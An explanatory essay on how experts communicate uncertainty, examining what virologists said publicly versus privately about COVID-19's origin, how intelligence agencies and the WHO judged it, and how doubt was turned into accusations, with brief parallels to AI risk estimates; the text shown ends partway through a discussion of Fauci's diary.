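# Communicating expert uncertainty: the COVID-19 origins dispute and what it teaches about AI risk estimates

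## Expert uncertainty, and the two cases compared

Expert uncertainty is what specialists do not know about a question, whether each of them is unsure or they disagree. Communicating it means telling people outside the field how much the specialists know. Most of those people cannot judge the evidence themselves, so they have to decide whom to believe, and sometimes whether to take a vaccine or support a law, based on what experts tell them.

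When experts do not know the answer, they could lead with whatever the field agrees on, so that nobody mistakes a small doubt for a large one. Or they could state the doubts and the odds from the start, because people who discover them later may stop listening. Both approaches rest on guesses about how audiences react. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) reports that many scientists and policymakers assume admitting doubt looks incompetent and lowers trust, while the philosopher Onora O'Neill has suggested that openness might build trust.

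Virologists faced this choice in early 2020 over the origin of COVID-19, and some of them voiced doubts in private that they left out of their public statements. AI researchers now face the same choice and disagree openly, mostly about two kinds of estimate. P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as a 50% chance that it will outperform the best human scientists by 2030.

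### Kinds of doubt

Suppose a town asks ten engineers for the chance that an old dam will fail within a decade. In one case, all ten answer 5%, give or take two points. In another, five answer 1% and five answer 9%. The average is 5% both times, but the town learns that the engineers largely agree in the first case and are divided in the second.

The first town has technical uncertainty, which is uncertainty in a measurement or estimate, usually given as a range or margin of error. The second has consensus uncertainty, which appears as disagreement among experts. Both terms come from *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020), which also describes two other kinds, known gaps in knowledge and the possibility that future research will overturn today's best answer. An average hides consensus uncertainty. If the second town hears only "5%",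 it doesn't learn that none of its engineers believes that number, or that half of them think the dam is nine times as dangerous as the other half do.

Calibration is the match between how confident people say they are and how often they are right. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred predictions a 70% chance, about 70 of them should come true. The forecaster is overconfident if only 50 do and underconfident if 90 do. Measuring calibration requires many questions with known answers, which is a problem in both cases here. The origin of the pandemic is a single question that may never get a firm answer, and if a forecast of human extinction came true, no one would be alive to score it. At most, anyone can check an expert's record on smaller questions.

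Likelihood and confidence are the pair of terms that causes the most trouble. Likelihood is how probable a claim is, and confidence is how good the evidence behind that judgement is. Suppose one coin lands heads in seven of ten spins and another in 700 of a thousand. Going by the spins alone, the estimated chance of heads next time is 70% for both coins. But if ten more spins of each coin bring only three heads each, the first estimate drops to 50% and the second barely moves. Van der Bles and colleagues call these two levels direct and indirect uncertainty, and compare them to a criminal trial, where the probability that the accused is guilty is distinct from the credibility of a witness.

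The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines "likely" as a probability of 66% or more. Confidence has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality and consistency of the evidence and how far experts agree. IPCC authors are not supposed to treat confidence as a probability.

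American intelligence agencies also use both likelihood and confidence, and the COVID-19 dispute shows how easily readers miss one of them. In January 2025 the CIA released its judgement, made with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely than a natural one. CP24 (2025) explained that low confidence suggests the evidence is deficient, inconclusive or contradictory. Readers who take "low confidence" to mean "unlikely" reverse the finding, while those who notice only "more likely" don't learn how weak the evidence is. The IPCC rules discourage this pairing, since authors are supposed to have high or very high confidence before they put a probability on an event. A p(doom) quoted on its own has a related defect, because it gives a likelihood without a confidence level.

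### What outsiders misread

Scientists treat their claims as provisional. Gustafson and Rice, drawing on the philosopher Karl Popper, explain that research can disprove a hypothesis but can only support one for the time being. This helps scientists in the laboratory but weakens their position in public argument. *Simple solutions to wicked problems*, a study of people who promoted anti-vaccine conspiracy theories, points out that requiring every claim to stay open to refutation also leaves it open to attack by anyone who wants to discredit it.

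Uncertain experts revise their judgements, and this looks bad from outside. Scientists changed what they told the public about COVID-19 as they learned more, and the apparent inconsistencies fed mistrust, according to *I Did My Own Research*, a paper on overconfidence and belief in conspiracy theories. A change of mind often follows a new fact, as people expect, but the CIA reached its 2025 judgement without any new intelligence.

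Experts can also look at the same evidence and disagree. In 2021 four American intelligence agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards a natural origin, one agency leaned towards a laboratory origin, and analysts at three more could not settle on either. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees those agencies, attributed most of the split to how they weighed intelligence reports, scientific papers and the gaps in both, in its *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*. Experts can disagree like this without anyone lying, though a viewer who sees two officials contradict each other may well suspect that one is.

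Experts on the origins of COVID-19 can honestly be described as divided or as largely in agreement, depending on which experts are meant. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) reports that virologists who study pandemic origins are much less divided than the intelligence agencies and describe the evidence for an animal source as overwhelming. But in *The COVID 'Lab Leak' Theory Isn't Just a Rightwing Conspiracy* (2025), the journalist Jane Qiu describes meeting many respected specialists in emerging diseases who think the question is far from settled.

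For COVID-19, the most important misreading is to take "no evidence for" as "evidence against". A failed search counts against a claim only to the extent that the search would have succeeded if the claim were true. Suppose there is an even chance that you left your keys in the kitchen. You could truthfully say "I found no keys" after a thorough search or after a glance through the door. If the thorough search would find the keys nine times in ten when they are there, finding nothing lowers the chance that they are in the kitchen from 50% to about 9%. If the glance would find them one time in ten, finding nothing lowers it only to about 47%.

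The search for evidence of a laboratory accident has been limited, so finding none is only weak evidence against one. ODNI (2023) reported no direct evidence that a specific research accident at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the main laboratory under suspicion, could have started the pandemic. But an advisory group of the World Health Organization (WHO) asked China for the health records of laboratory staff and for biosafety documents, and never received what it needed. The group therefore concluded in WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) that it could neither rule out an accident nor prove one. Likewise, nobody has found an infected animal from the Wuhan market where many of the first known patients worked or shopped, but this is weak evidence against a natural origin because nobody has thoroughly traced the farms and traders that supplied the market.

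Precise numbers can still be misread. Michigan Public reports that Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist who worked on the market studies, told NPR in 2022 that there was a "1 in 10,000" likelihood of a coincidence in which a virus from a laboratory first shows up as a cluster of cases at the market. This most naturally means that such a cluster would be very surprising if the virus had come from a laboratory. That is different from a 1-in-10,000 chance that the virus did come from a laboratory, which would also depend on how plausible each origin was beforehand and how well each explains the cluster. Confusing the two probabilities is known as the prosecutor's fallacy. For example, if one person in ten million has the DNA profile found at a crime scene, it does not follow that a suspect who matches it has a one-in-ten-million chance of being innocent.

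### Four claims about COVID-19

People who argue about "the lab leak" often mean different things by it. Natural spillover is the hypothesis that the virus passed to humans from an animal outside any laboratory. The lab leak hypothesis is that the pandemic began with a research accident, whether or not anyone had altered the virus, so it covers two of the claims below. The fourth claim, that the virus was a deliberate weapon, falls under neither hypothesis.

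| Claim | WHO's advisory group, 2025 | US intelligence agencies, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural spillover | Best supported by the available data, but not conclusive | Plausible; the National Intelligence Council and four agencies thought it most likely |
| Accident with an unaltered virus | Could neither rule it out nor prove it | Plausible; two agencies thought some laboratory-associated incident most likely |
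| Accident with an altered virus | No scientific evidence favouring it over natural mutation and recombination | Almost all judged that nobody had genetically engineered the virus; most judged that no laboratory had adapted it |
| Deliberate weapon | Not among the hypotheses it assessed | All judged that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon |

An accident with an unaltered virus covers more than the word "leak" suggests. ODNI includes incidents during field sampling, so a researcher catching the virus from a bat in a cave would count as such an accident, even if no sample ever reached Wuhan.

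"Altered" covers both genetic engineering and laboratory adaptation. Genetic engineers make targeted edits to a genome. In laboratory adaptation, researchers pass a virus repeatedly through cells or animals so that it evolves faster, but they don't choose the changes. Scientists at the Wuhan institute had engineered other coronaviruses, but the agencies had no information that this work involved the pandemic virus or anything close enough to be its source. The nearest known relatives are about 96 to 97% similar to the pandemic virus, and a direct ancestor would have to be more than 99% similar. One standard engineering technique leaves no trace in the genome, as a student at the institute showed in a 2017 dissertation, so a genome with no signs of engineering is weaker evidence against it than it first appears.

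The claim that the virus was built as a weapon has the least evidence behind it but has spread widely. *Critical Rationalism and Trust in Science* describes how allegations that China made the virus for warfare merged with older stories about 5G masts and drug companies. Milder language can also blur the line between a laboratory leak and a weapon. According to Michigan Public's summary in July 2026, Senator Rand Paul and the Trump administration hold that the virus leaked from a Chinese laboratory "either accidentally or intentionally", which puts the two possibilities on an equal footing. All the agencies call a laboratory-associated origin plausible, but none of them thinks the virus was built as a weapon, and they judged in 2021 that Chinese officials had not known of it before the outbreak.

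The lab leak hypothesis is not in itself a conspiracy theory. Edward Holmes and three other virologists and evolutionary biologists acknowledge this in the University of Sydney's *COVID conspiracies are threatening efforts to prepare for the next pandemic* (2025), although they argued for a natural origin in 2020 and have faced years of abuse for it. They write that they took the possibility of a laboratory origin seriously and still do, but see no evidence for it.

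A conspiracy theory explains events by a secret plot and treats missing or contrary evidence as proof of that plot. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *How conspiracists exploited COVID-19 science* contrasts an untidy world of randomness and innocent mistakes with the one conspiracy theorists imagine, where powerful people hide malign intent. A laboratory accident is consistent with the untidy world. Someone who believes one happened can still name findings that would change their mind, such as an infected animal traced to one of the market's suppliers.

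The Chinese government has withheld data, and it is reasonable to be suspicious, but it is a mistake to treat the refusal as an admission of guilt. In 2021 ODNI attributed China's obstruction partly to its government's own uncertainty about where an investigation might lead. Officials who did not know whether their laboratory was at fault would also have had reason to withhold data.

### A test for exploitation

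Exploiting uncertainty means using experts' real doubts to argue for a conclusion that those doubts do not support. The working test is whether the speaker's conclusion follows from the doubt the experts expressed.

Suppose the chief engineer in the town whose engineers split between 1% and 9% told residents that the dam was certainly sound, but wrote to a colleague that she leaned towards 9%, and a newspaper printed the letter. One resident quotes it at a public meeting and argues that she misled the town, that her next reassurance deserves less trust, and that the council should pay for test drilling. These conclusions follow from the letter, so this is legitimate criticism, however much it embarrasses the engineers. A second resident reads out the same sentences and concludes that the water company means to flood the valley and take the land. This is exploitation, because doubt about whether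 concrete will hold has no bearing on what the company intends. A council member who wants to save money also exploits the letter when he suggests, more calmly, that the town may as well cancel its inspections since the engineers cannot agree. Half of them put the risk at 9%, which is a reason to inspect more.

The test does not depend on motive, so its result is the same even if the first resident loathes the chief engineer and the second is sincerely frightened. Cecília Tomori (2021), in *Scientists*, a column in the journal *Nature*, advises researchers to acknowledge genuine debate and to stay alert to one another's political and commercial connections. Such connections are a good reason to examine an argument more closely, but they cannot settle whether it is sound. Failing the test also does not make a conclusion false. If the second resident produces the company's plans for the valley,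 the town should judge the plans, but he cannot use the engineers' doubt as a substitute for them.

The size of a doubt matters as well as its subject. A 9% risk justifies drilling, but not announcing that the dam will probably fail. The test is hardest to apply here because it depends on how large the experts' doubt was, and experts who admit to being unsure often don't say.

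## What virologists said in public and wrote in private about the origin of COVID-19

On 17 March 2020 *Nature Medicine* published "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2", a short paper on where the virus behind COVID-19 came from. Its authors were Kristian Andersen of Scripps Research, Edward Holmes of the University of Sydney, Andrew Rambaut of the University of Edinburgh, Robert Garry of Tulane University and Ian Lipkin of Columbia University. After comparing the virus's genome with those of related viruses, they wrote that it was "not a laboratory construct or a purposefully manipulated virus", and that they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible". Readers had opened the paper online more than five million times by July 2023, according to *Amid Partisan Politicking, Revelations on a Covid Origins Article* (Tobias, 2023).

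All the authors except Lipkin had discussed the question on Slack for weeks, and were still doing so in September 2021. A subcommittee of the House of Representatives made some of their messages public in 2023. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, released more on 21 July 2026 (Office of Senator Rand Paul, 2026). Outsiders can therefore compare what these experts told the public with what they told one another, sometimes on the same day.

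### From the conference call to the paper

Two discoveries alarmed the virologists in January 2020. The new virus had a furin cleavage site, which helps it enter human cells and which its known close relatives lacked. The Wuhan Institute of Virology then announced that it held a bat virus 96% similar to the new one. The *Visual timeline* from U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group sharply critical of the virologists, quotes Andersen's private view that the genome was "inconsistent with expectations from evolutionary theory".

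On 1 February Jeremy Farrar, then head of the Wellcome Trust, a large British funder of medical research, organised a conference call about these concerns. Anthony Fauci, who ran the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, and Francis Collins, who ran its parent agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), joined at least eleven other scientists, according to the staff memorandum for the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic's *Hearing on "Investigating the Proximal Origin of a Cover Up"* (2023). Andersen and Holmes described their concerns. Two European virologists, Ron Fouchier and Christian Drosten, objected strongly to the idea that anyone had engineered the virus.

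Accounts differ slightly on how the experts on the call were divided. Minutes written afterwards described them as leaning towards a laboratory escape, according to The Intercept's *House Republicans Accidentally Released a Trove of Damning Covid Documents* (2023). Fauci wrote in his diary that about half of the scientists thought the virus looked "constructed", according to Paul's office. By either account, a laboratory origin was a mainstream view among them.

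Andersen then opened a Slack channel named "Project Wuhan Engineering". He wrote there that a laboratory escape was "so friggin' likely to have happened", because people in Wuhan were already doing this kind of work. On 2 February he called an accidental release "highly likely" and "not some fringe theory", though he thought nobody would ever prove it either way. The same day, Garry told his colleagues that he could not think of a plausible natural route from the known bat virus to the new one.

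Rambaut agreed that the coincidences smelled "really fishy", but he foresaw a "shitshow" if anyone serious accused China of even an accidental release. He therefore suggested they say that, because there was no evidence of a specifically engineered virus, they could not distinguish natural evolution from an escape and were "content with ascribing it to natural processes". Andersen called this very reasonable but regretted that politics had entered the science. Tobias reports that Rambaut has since told the *New York Times* that the genome gave no sign of anything but a virus from nature, and that people should not make accusations without evidence.

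His explanation covers only part of what he had proposed. When the evidence is thin, it is sensible not to accuse anyone and honest to say "we cannot tell," but being unable to tell is no reason to ascribe the virus to nature. Anyone who heard only the last part of Rambaut's proposed wording would have drawn a conclusion that he had just said the evidence could not support.

Some of the public and private statements from that week conflict less than critics suggest. On 4 February, Andersen urged the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine to speak more firmly against "fringe" and "crackpot" theories that someone had engineered the virus. U.S. Right to Know presents this as an exact reversal of what he had written two days earlier, but he had then called an accidental escape "highly likely", and an escape need not involve deliberate engineering. His statements about the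 genome do conflict. He told the Academies that it was consistent with natural evolution, days after writing privately that it did not match expectations from evolutionary theory.

Andersen and his co-authors posted an early version of their paper online in mid-February. The same day, Andersen conceded to colleagues that Tom Cotton, a Republican senator who had voiced suspicions about the Wuhan institute, "isn't totally wrong". On 19 February, 27 scientists published a letter in *The Lancet* that condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin", with no exception for an accident. Peter Daszak had drafted the letter. His organisation, EcoHealth Alliance, had worked with the Wuhan institute on bat coronaviruses, and the journal later published a fuller account of his competing interests.

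Andersen took a very different position on 20 February, in a reply to an editor at *Nature*. The journal, the first to which he and his colleagues had submitted their paper, had just rejected it, and one reviewer had worried that leaving a laboratory origin open would feed conspiracy theories. Andersen replied that he and his colleagues had set out hoping to refute such theories, but the data did not allow it. He wrote that a laboratory origin "must be considered as a serious scientific theory" and that the coronaviruses recently found in pangolins, scaly mammals sold for food and medicine, did not help to refute it.

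Less than four weeks later, the same authors wrote in *Nature Medicine* that no laboratory scenario was plausible. U.S. Right to Know notes that an earlier draft had called a laboratory origin "not necessary" to explain the virus, which is a much weaker claim, because an explanation can be unnecessary and still be plausible.

The published paper, which Andersen signed, called a laboratory origin implausible, but it also stated that nobody could yet prove or disprove the competing theories and that new data might shift the balance between them. Andersen dropped these caveats when he spoke to the press. He said that scientists could "firmly determine that SARS-CoV-2 originated through natural processes", in Lab Manager's *COVID-19 Epidemic Has a Natural Origin, Scientists Say*. Less than a month earlier, he had told an editor that a laboratory origin was a serious theory.

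### The messages after publication

Messages that Garry, Holmes and Andersen exchanged in May and June 2020 confirm critics' long-held suspicion that the authors still had some doubts after March. The messages also contain much that counts in the authors' favour.

In early May Holmes learned that a British newspaper planned to accuse him of being in China's pay. He complained to his colleagues that they had been among the first to raise the possibility of a laboratory escape, "although I obviously can't say that". Andersen answered that their conclusions were solid and stuck "100% to the science". Pielke quotes both remarks in *We Just Need to Re-Convince Ourselves It's Coincidence*, a critical commentary on the 2026 releases. Because Andersen was writing to friends and had no audience to impress, his reply is fairly good evidence that he believed the paper at that point.

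An exchange on 23 May is harder to excuse. Holmes had been thinking about the Global Virome Project, a plan to collect and sequence a vast number of animal viruses. He reasoned that scientists would have to run hundreds of thousands of risky experiments to learn which of the viruses threatened people. "Even if we don't think the virus came out of a lab," he asked, "surely this is now an unacceptable risk?" Garry replied that the point "needs to see the light of day". Holmes wondered how to make it "without encouraging the lab escape crowd", and Andersen answered that this concern was exactly why he had kept quiet. Holmes then said he would think about how to do it.

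The exchange shows that they did not think the virus had come from a laboratory. But Holmes's worry did not depend on where the virus came from. He thought a large research programme was too dangerous. Governments and funders would want to hear that from a leading virologist, but he and Andersen hesitated to tell them because other people might welcome it too.

On 11 June Andersen reopened the main question, telling the group that "some smoking(ish) guns" were making him uncomfortable, mostly to do with the furin cleavage site. He saw no hard evidence either way and could not rule out that somebody had put the site there, though he was not saying that anyone had. He then wrote, "Our paper was pretty strong in saying 'there's no way'", but added that he had "less confidence in that statement at this stage". Paul's committee made these lines famous six years later.

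Holmes resisted, asking what the new evidence was supposed to be. He pointed out that furin cleavage sites are common in natural viruses and said the case against a laboratory escape had grown stronger since they wrote the paper. When Andersen offered to draw up a table of everything that bothered him, "including the silly stuff", Holmes asked for a column of possible natural explanations. Andersen replied that he agreed with Holmes about the wider picture and "still" believed the virus was natural, but that two of the paper's supporting arguments now looked weaker to him. He also thought the paper was wrong to describe risky coronavirus work as done around the world, because as far as he knew one type was done only at the Wuhan institute.

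That afternoon he also wrote that "given no data, I find both scenarios to be equally probable". Without its first three words, the quotation becomes a claim that the evidence was evenly balanced. In the same message, he said that the data available when he wrote the paper had left him "highly skewed towards 'natural'", and that he was now moving "towards the middle (again)".

The group then held a video call. About three and a half hours after the "equally probable" message, Andersen posted "Eddie: 80/20" and "Kristian: 70/30". Within half an hour Holmes answered "90/10. I think." Andersen's only heading was a bat emoji followed by a slash and the letter n, and he didn't say which number in each pair was for a natural origin. The rest of the thread leaves little doubt that it was the first, since Holmes had argued for a natural origin all afternoon and Andersen had said he still believed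 in one. On that reading, Andersen put the probability of a laboratory origin at 30%, and Holmes's figure was 20%, then 10%. Holmes may have changed his mind, or he may have been correcting Andersen's note of what he had said on the call.

*Slack Messages Reveal Proximal Origin Authors Privately Doubted the Science*, from Paul's Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, reports the odds correctly but compares them with the wrong claim. It contrasts them with the paper's "public assertion that there was no way the virus had been manipulated". The words "no way" come from the private message in which Andersen summed up his own paper from memory. The odds also covered any laboratory origin, including an accident with an unaltered virus, so they do not measure belief in manipulation. A fair comparison is with the paper's sentence rejecting every type of laboratory scenario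 as implausible, and the gap there is still wide. Few people would call a 30% chance of rain implausible. On the scale that the IPCC uses for climate research, 30% counts as "unlikely" and 10% as "very unlikely".

Andersen's private position in June 2020 was roughly that a natural origin was 70% likely and that the evidence was poor. Neither he nor his co-authors publicly corrected or qualified the paper to reflect this.

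Their doubts returned again in September 2021, when someone leaked a 2018 grant proposal. EcoHealth Alliance had asked a US defence agency to fund work with the Wuhan institute on furin cleavage sites in bat coronaviruses, and the agency had refused. Holmes wrote that there was still no evidence that the institute had ever held the virus, but he found it "very striking" that such a virus had turned up in a city named in the proposal. Andersen said they should not dismiss the matter out of hand, and within hours he was comparing genomes with the sites in the proposal.

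Pielke takes his title from Rambaut's message that morning that they "just need to re-convince ourselves it is coincidence". To him this sounds like someone who knows which answer he wants, rather than a scientist following the evidence. But Pielke leaves out that Rambaut had written a few minutes earlier that if they found anything suspicious, it would be "better that we say it and then address it". Rambaut then recommended that they "stay off email", or "carefully curate some emails for the FOI records", meaning the records that journalists and others can demand under freedom of information laws. Andersen agreed that they should look into the matter first and start an email chain afterwards.

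### The authors' defence

The virologists have answered their critics for years, and their case is better than the most notorious quotations suggest. The Los Angeles Times' *House Republicans give a crash course in how to concoct a conspiracy* (2023) recounts from their written testimony that they began looking into the virus's origin in January 2020, when almost nothing was known about it. They raised the possibility of a laboratory origin themselves and within days took it to some of the most powerful research funders in the world, which people trying to hide an accident would be unlikely to do. Andersen testified that Farrar, Fauci and Collins had all encouraged them to look harder at the idea that the virus was engineered or came from a laboratory (Gounder, *Fact-check*, 2026).

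New evidence also gave them a reason to change their minds. At first the new virus seemed suspiciously good at binding to human cells. Then the authors saw that a coronavirus from pangolins had almost the same binding region. If the region occurs in a wild animal, nature can produce it and a laboratory isn't needed to explain it. U.S. Right to Know correctly objects that the pangolin virus was only about 90% similar to the human one overall, far too distant to be its ancestor, but the argument holds whether or not pangolins had anything to do with the outbreak. It didn't extend to the furin cleavage site, which the pangolin virus lacked.

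In private, scientists try out ideas that they half believe, exaggerate and argue the other side, and they could not work if every message had to meet the standard of a published paper. Andersen said that his messages revealed only "scientists doing science and having private conversations", according to Public, an outlet hostile to him. The Australian Academy of Science defended the authors on similar grounds in August 2023, arguing that it is easy to compare early thoughts from an email chain with later conclusions and presume that pressure caused the difference, when the evidence may have caused it. Holmes was angrier, calling the House hearing "a McCarthy-era show trial" in the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Scientists grilled on covid lab-leak theory in House*, and saying that the authors had suffered three and a half years of harassment for writing a scientific paper.

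At that hearing, in July 2023, Garry said of the paper that "we specifically did not rule out a laboratory origin", and that it had discussed one as the third of three scenarios. The transcript is in the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic's *Investigating the Proximal Origin of a Cover Up* (2023). The paper did discuss a laboratory origin, but in order to reject it as implausible, and most readers will see little difference between that and ruling it out.

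The messages of 1 and 2 February fit this defence well. The authors had a suspicion, said so bluntly to one another and to their funders, and went looking for evidence. The scientific discussion in the 11 June thread fits it too, since one author raises doubts and another makes him justify each of them. The thread also supports Andersen's sworn statement that, by the time the final version of the paper came out, he no longer thought the virus had arisen in laboratory cultures. In June 2020, three years before anyone asked him under oath, he told his colleagues that he had been strongly inclined towards a natural origin when he wrote it. Pielke's conclusion that the authors never believed what they had published goes further than the messages support.

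The date of the 20 February letter to *Nature* weakens the defence that new evidence changed the scientists' minds. By then Andersen and his colleagues had already studied the pangolin sequences carefully, and he still held that a laboratory origin deserved to be taken seriously. If new evidence made it implausible by 17 March, most of that evidence must have arrived in under four weeks, and they have not clearly identified it. Another possible explanation is that they needed to satisfy a second journal. The Intercept reports that they strengthened the paper's language against a laboratory leak between the two submissions.

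The defence that the authors changed their minds also doesn't explain the silence after June 2020. If they were right to drop their suspicions when the evidence changed, Andersen had the same reason to tell readers when he lost confidence in part of the paper. He told Congress in 2023 that later studies had only strengthened the case for a natural origin, and did not mention that he had wavered in between. Nor does the defence cover the exchange about the Global Virome Project or the advice to stay off email, since neither concerns what the evidence showed.

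How far officials shaped the paper is also disputed. Andersen testified that Fauci had not influenced it, and that the only edit anyone suggested came from Farrar, who wanted one "unlikely" changed to "improbable". Gounder, who checked Paul's statements at a hearing in July 2026, found no evidence that Fauci had edited the paper, but thought it fair to criticise him for citing it in public without disclosing his part in the discussions behind it. The Intercept reported that Farrar had passed drafts to Fauci and Collins. It also reported that Holmes apologised to a colleague on 16 February because "the last bit had to be done without you", and mentioned "pressure from on high". He may have meant pressure to finish quickly, since NIH press officers had been asking when the paper would be ready.

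### How widely experts disagreed

In June 2020 Andersen also told his co-authors privately that he had been explaining to "a ton of scientists" why the virus was natural, and was surprised that most of them thought a connection with the laboratory was likely. Some of them did similar experiments themselves and knew the risks. These conversations were not a survey, but anyone who had read only the *Lancet* letter and "Proximal Origin" would have thought that almost no scientists held this view.

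In May 2021, some of them were among 18 scientists who published a letter in *Science* arguing that an accidental release and a natural spillover both remained viable, and calling for a proper investigation of each. Another signatory was Ralph Baric, an American coronavirus specialist who had worked with the Wuhan institute and was a partner in the 2018 grant proposal. A year earlier, according to Pielke, Holmes had remarked in private that "Proximal Origin" had done Baric "a MASSIVE favour", because he would otherwise have been "in the cross-hairs". The evolutionary biologist Michael Worobey also signed the letter. He later came to favour a natural origin after studying the early cases around the Wuhan market, and said so publicly.

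The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, published a survey in 2024 that asked 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other specialists from around the world how likely they thought each origin was. On average they gave a natural origin 77% and a research-related accident 21%. About a fifth of them thought an accident was the more likely of the two. The average therefore obscures a division, as it did for the engineers and their dam, although here one camp is much larger than the other.

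Andersen's private estimate of 30% in 2020 was a little above the average that the field reported four years later, and Holmes's 10% to 20% was a little below it, so neither opinion was unusual. The notable gap was between the certainty expressed in the paper and the much lower certainty its authors had within three months.

American intelligence agencies have also split. By the July 2023 hearing, the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory origin, with different degrees of confidence, and the CIA was undecided. In January 2025 the CIA also came to favour a laboratory origin.

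| Judgement | Who held it in January 2025 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Natural origin more likely | National Intelligence Council and four agencies | Low |
| Laboratory origin more likely | FBI | Moderate |
| Laboratory origin more likely | Department of Energy | Low |
| Laboratory origin more likely | CIA | Low |
| Undecided | One further agency | None given |

Five of the eight agencies in this table favour a natural origin and three favour a laboratory origin, but the only judgement held with more than low confidence is for a laboratory. Neither count is strong evidence. The agencies share much of the same evidence, so their judgements are not independent, and nearly all of them rate that evidence as weak. The National Intelligence Council and the four agencies that agree with it hold almost the same view that Andersen expressed to his colleagues in June 2020, that a natural origin is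 more likely but the evidence is poor.

The WHO advisory group reported in June 2025, after more than three years of work. It favoured a spillover from animals, either directly from bats or through another species, but did not rule out an accident. Its members could not agree either. One resigned in the week of publication, and three others asked WHO to remove their names from the report.

### The evidence for each origin

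The case for a natural origin rests partly on precedent. Coronaviruses often cross between species, and several first infected people in the two decades before 2020, including the virus that caused the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003. Many of the first known COVID-19 patients had links to a Wuhan market that sold live wild mammals. Gounder explains that researchers who reanalysed swabs from the market found DNA from raccoon dogs, masked palm civets and bamboo rats concentrated in the samples that also contained the virus. This places animals that might have carried the virus in the same spots as the virus, though an infected shopper could also have left it there.

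Nobody has found an infected animal. Chinese officials took 457 samples from 18 species at the market and every one was negative, but they came from strays, pests, frozen goods and fish tanks. The mammals that had been on sale were gone by 1 January 2020, before testing began. Paul told the July 2026 hearing that investigators had tested 80,000 animals at the market. Gounder points out that this figure refers to samples from wildlife, livestock and poultry across 31 provinces, mostly taken in routine checks on farm animals.

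Supporters of the laboratory-accident hypothesis point out that the outbreak began in a city with a leading laboratory for bat coronaviruses, far from the southern Chinese caves where the virus's nearest known relatives live. The laboratory collected such viruses and experimented on them, sometimes under safety conditions that Andersen privately considered too lax for that work. Supporters also cite the virus's furin cleavage site and the 2018 proposal. Opponents reply that furin cleavage sites have evolved naturally in many other coronaviruses.

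No one has shown that the institute had the virus, or a direct ancestor of it, before the outbreak. The bat virus that alarmed Andersen in January 2020 cannot be that ancestor, because it and the pandemic virus diverged 20 to 50 years ago, according to Snopes' *The 'Occam's Razor Argument' Has Not Shifted* (2021). An accident at the institute would have required a different virus that its scientists had collected but never disclosed.

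Investigators have found neither an infected animal, which would be the strongest evidence for spillover from animals, nor an ancestral virus in the laboratory's freezers, which would be the strongest evidence for a laboratory leak. The Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium, a Johns Hopkins project that assessed new studies during the pandemic, noted in its comments on a review of the evidence that nobody had fully investigated either possibility and that it might be too late to obtain conclusive evidence.

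## How the uncertainty was turned into accusations and conspiracy theories

In November 2021 Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a communication scholar who directs the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, published a commentary on how conspiracy theorists had used the science of COVID-19 against scientists. According to the center's *How Conspiracy Theorists Exploited Covid-19 Science*, she argued that they had exploited three facts: scientific knowledge is provisional, scientists keep updating it, and research needs funding.

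Scientists ordinarily give provisional answers, update them and receive grants, but to anyone who already suspects a plot, these look like evasions, retractions and bribes. Conspiracy theorists also have an advantage over cautious scientists because they can offer certainty. Jamieson worried mainly about the practical effects. She thought conspiracy theorists had led "some susceptible individuals" to distrust health officials and then refuse masks and vaccines.

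Jamieson wrote her analysis more than a year and a half before Congress released the virologists' Slack messages. It fits honest scientists whose normal habits look suspicious to outsiders. It fits less well where someone did hide something, as a former adviser to Anthony Fauci pleaded guilty to doing in August 2026. So some of the accusations are sound, while others start from the same facts and go far beyond them.

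### Treating revision as proof of lying

If an expert says one thing in January and the opposite in April, the evidence may have changed, the expert may have made a mistake, or one of the statements may have been a lie. To prove a lie, an accuser has to show what the expert believed when making the false statement, not three months earlier. This is why private records are so valuable to accusers, and why their dates matter.

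By that standard, Kristian Andersen's firm statement to the press in March 2020 is damaging, because he had expressed doubt in a letter to *Nature* less than a month earlier. Critics can fairly say that he overstated his case and ask what changed. In 2021 he answered in general terms that "significant new data, extensive analyses, and many discussions" had led to the paper's conclusions.

The White House went much further on its web page *Lab Leak* (2025), claiming that Fauci prompted "Proximal Origin" in order to "push the preferred narrative" of a natural origin. The administration promoted the accusation again in July 2026 (Times of Oman, *White House reignites COVID lab-leak debate, accuses Fauci of pushing "preferred narrative"*, 2026). Fauci did take part in the discussions that led to the paper. But an author can lean towards a natural origin and exaggerate his certainty without being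 told to, and Andersen testified that Fauci had not influenced the paper.

*Simple solutions to wicked problems* recounts that governments insisted their policies were "led by the science" while scientists were still arguing about where the virus came from, how it spread, how to treat it and how far apart people should stand. This made revisions look worse than they were, because when a minister presents a best guess as settled science, changing it later sounds like admitting wrongdoing.

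### One diary entry, read in full

On 25 July 2026, four days before Fauci was due to appear at a Senate hearing, Senator Rand Paul released 1,141 pages of notes that Fauci had written between December 2019 and December 2022. Fauci has called them his personal diary. Paul said that what Fauci "wrote privately and what he told the country are two different stories", according to NPR's *Rand Paul releases Anthony Fauci's pandemic-era diary notes* (2026).

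Rand Paul's main evidence was Fauci's diary entry for 26 January 2020. Fauci wrote that the first infection "was not connected to the market" in Wuhan, and added, "Now we know the market was not the source, it was the amplifier." He meant that infected people had brought the virus to the market, where it spread quickly. Paul wrote on X that Fauci therefore "knew the Wuhan market was not the source of COVID" and "let the country believe otherwise anyway", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul trolls Fauci over diary entries*.

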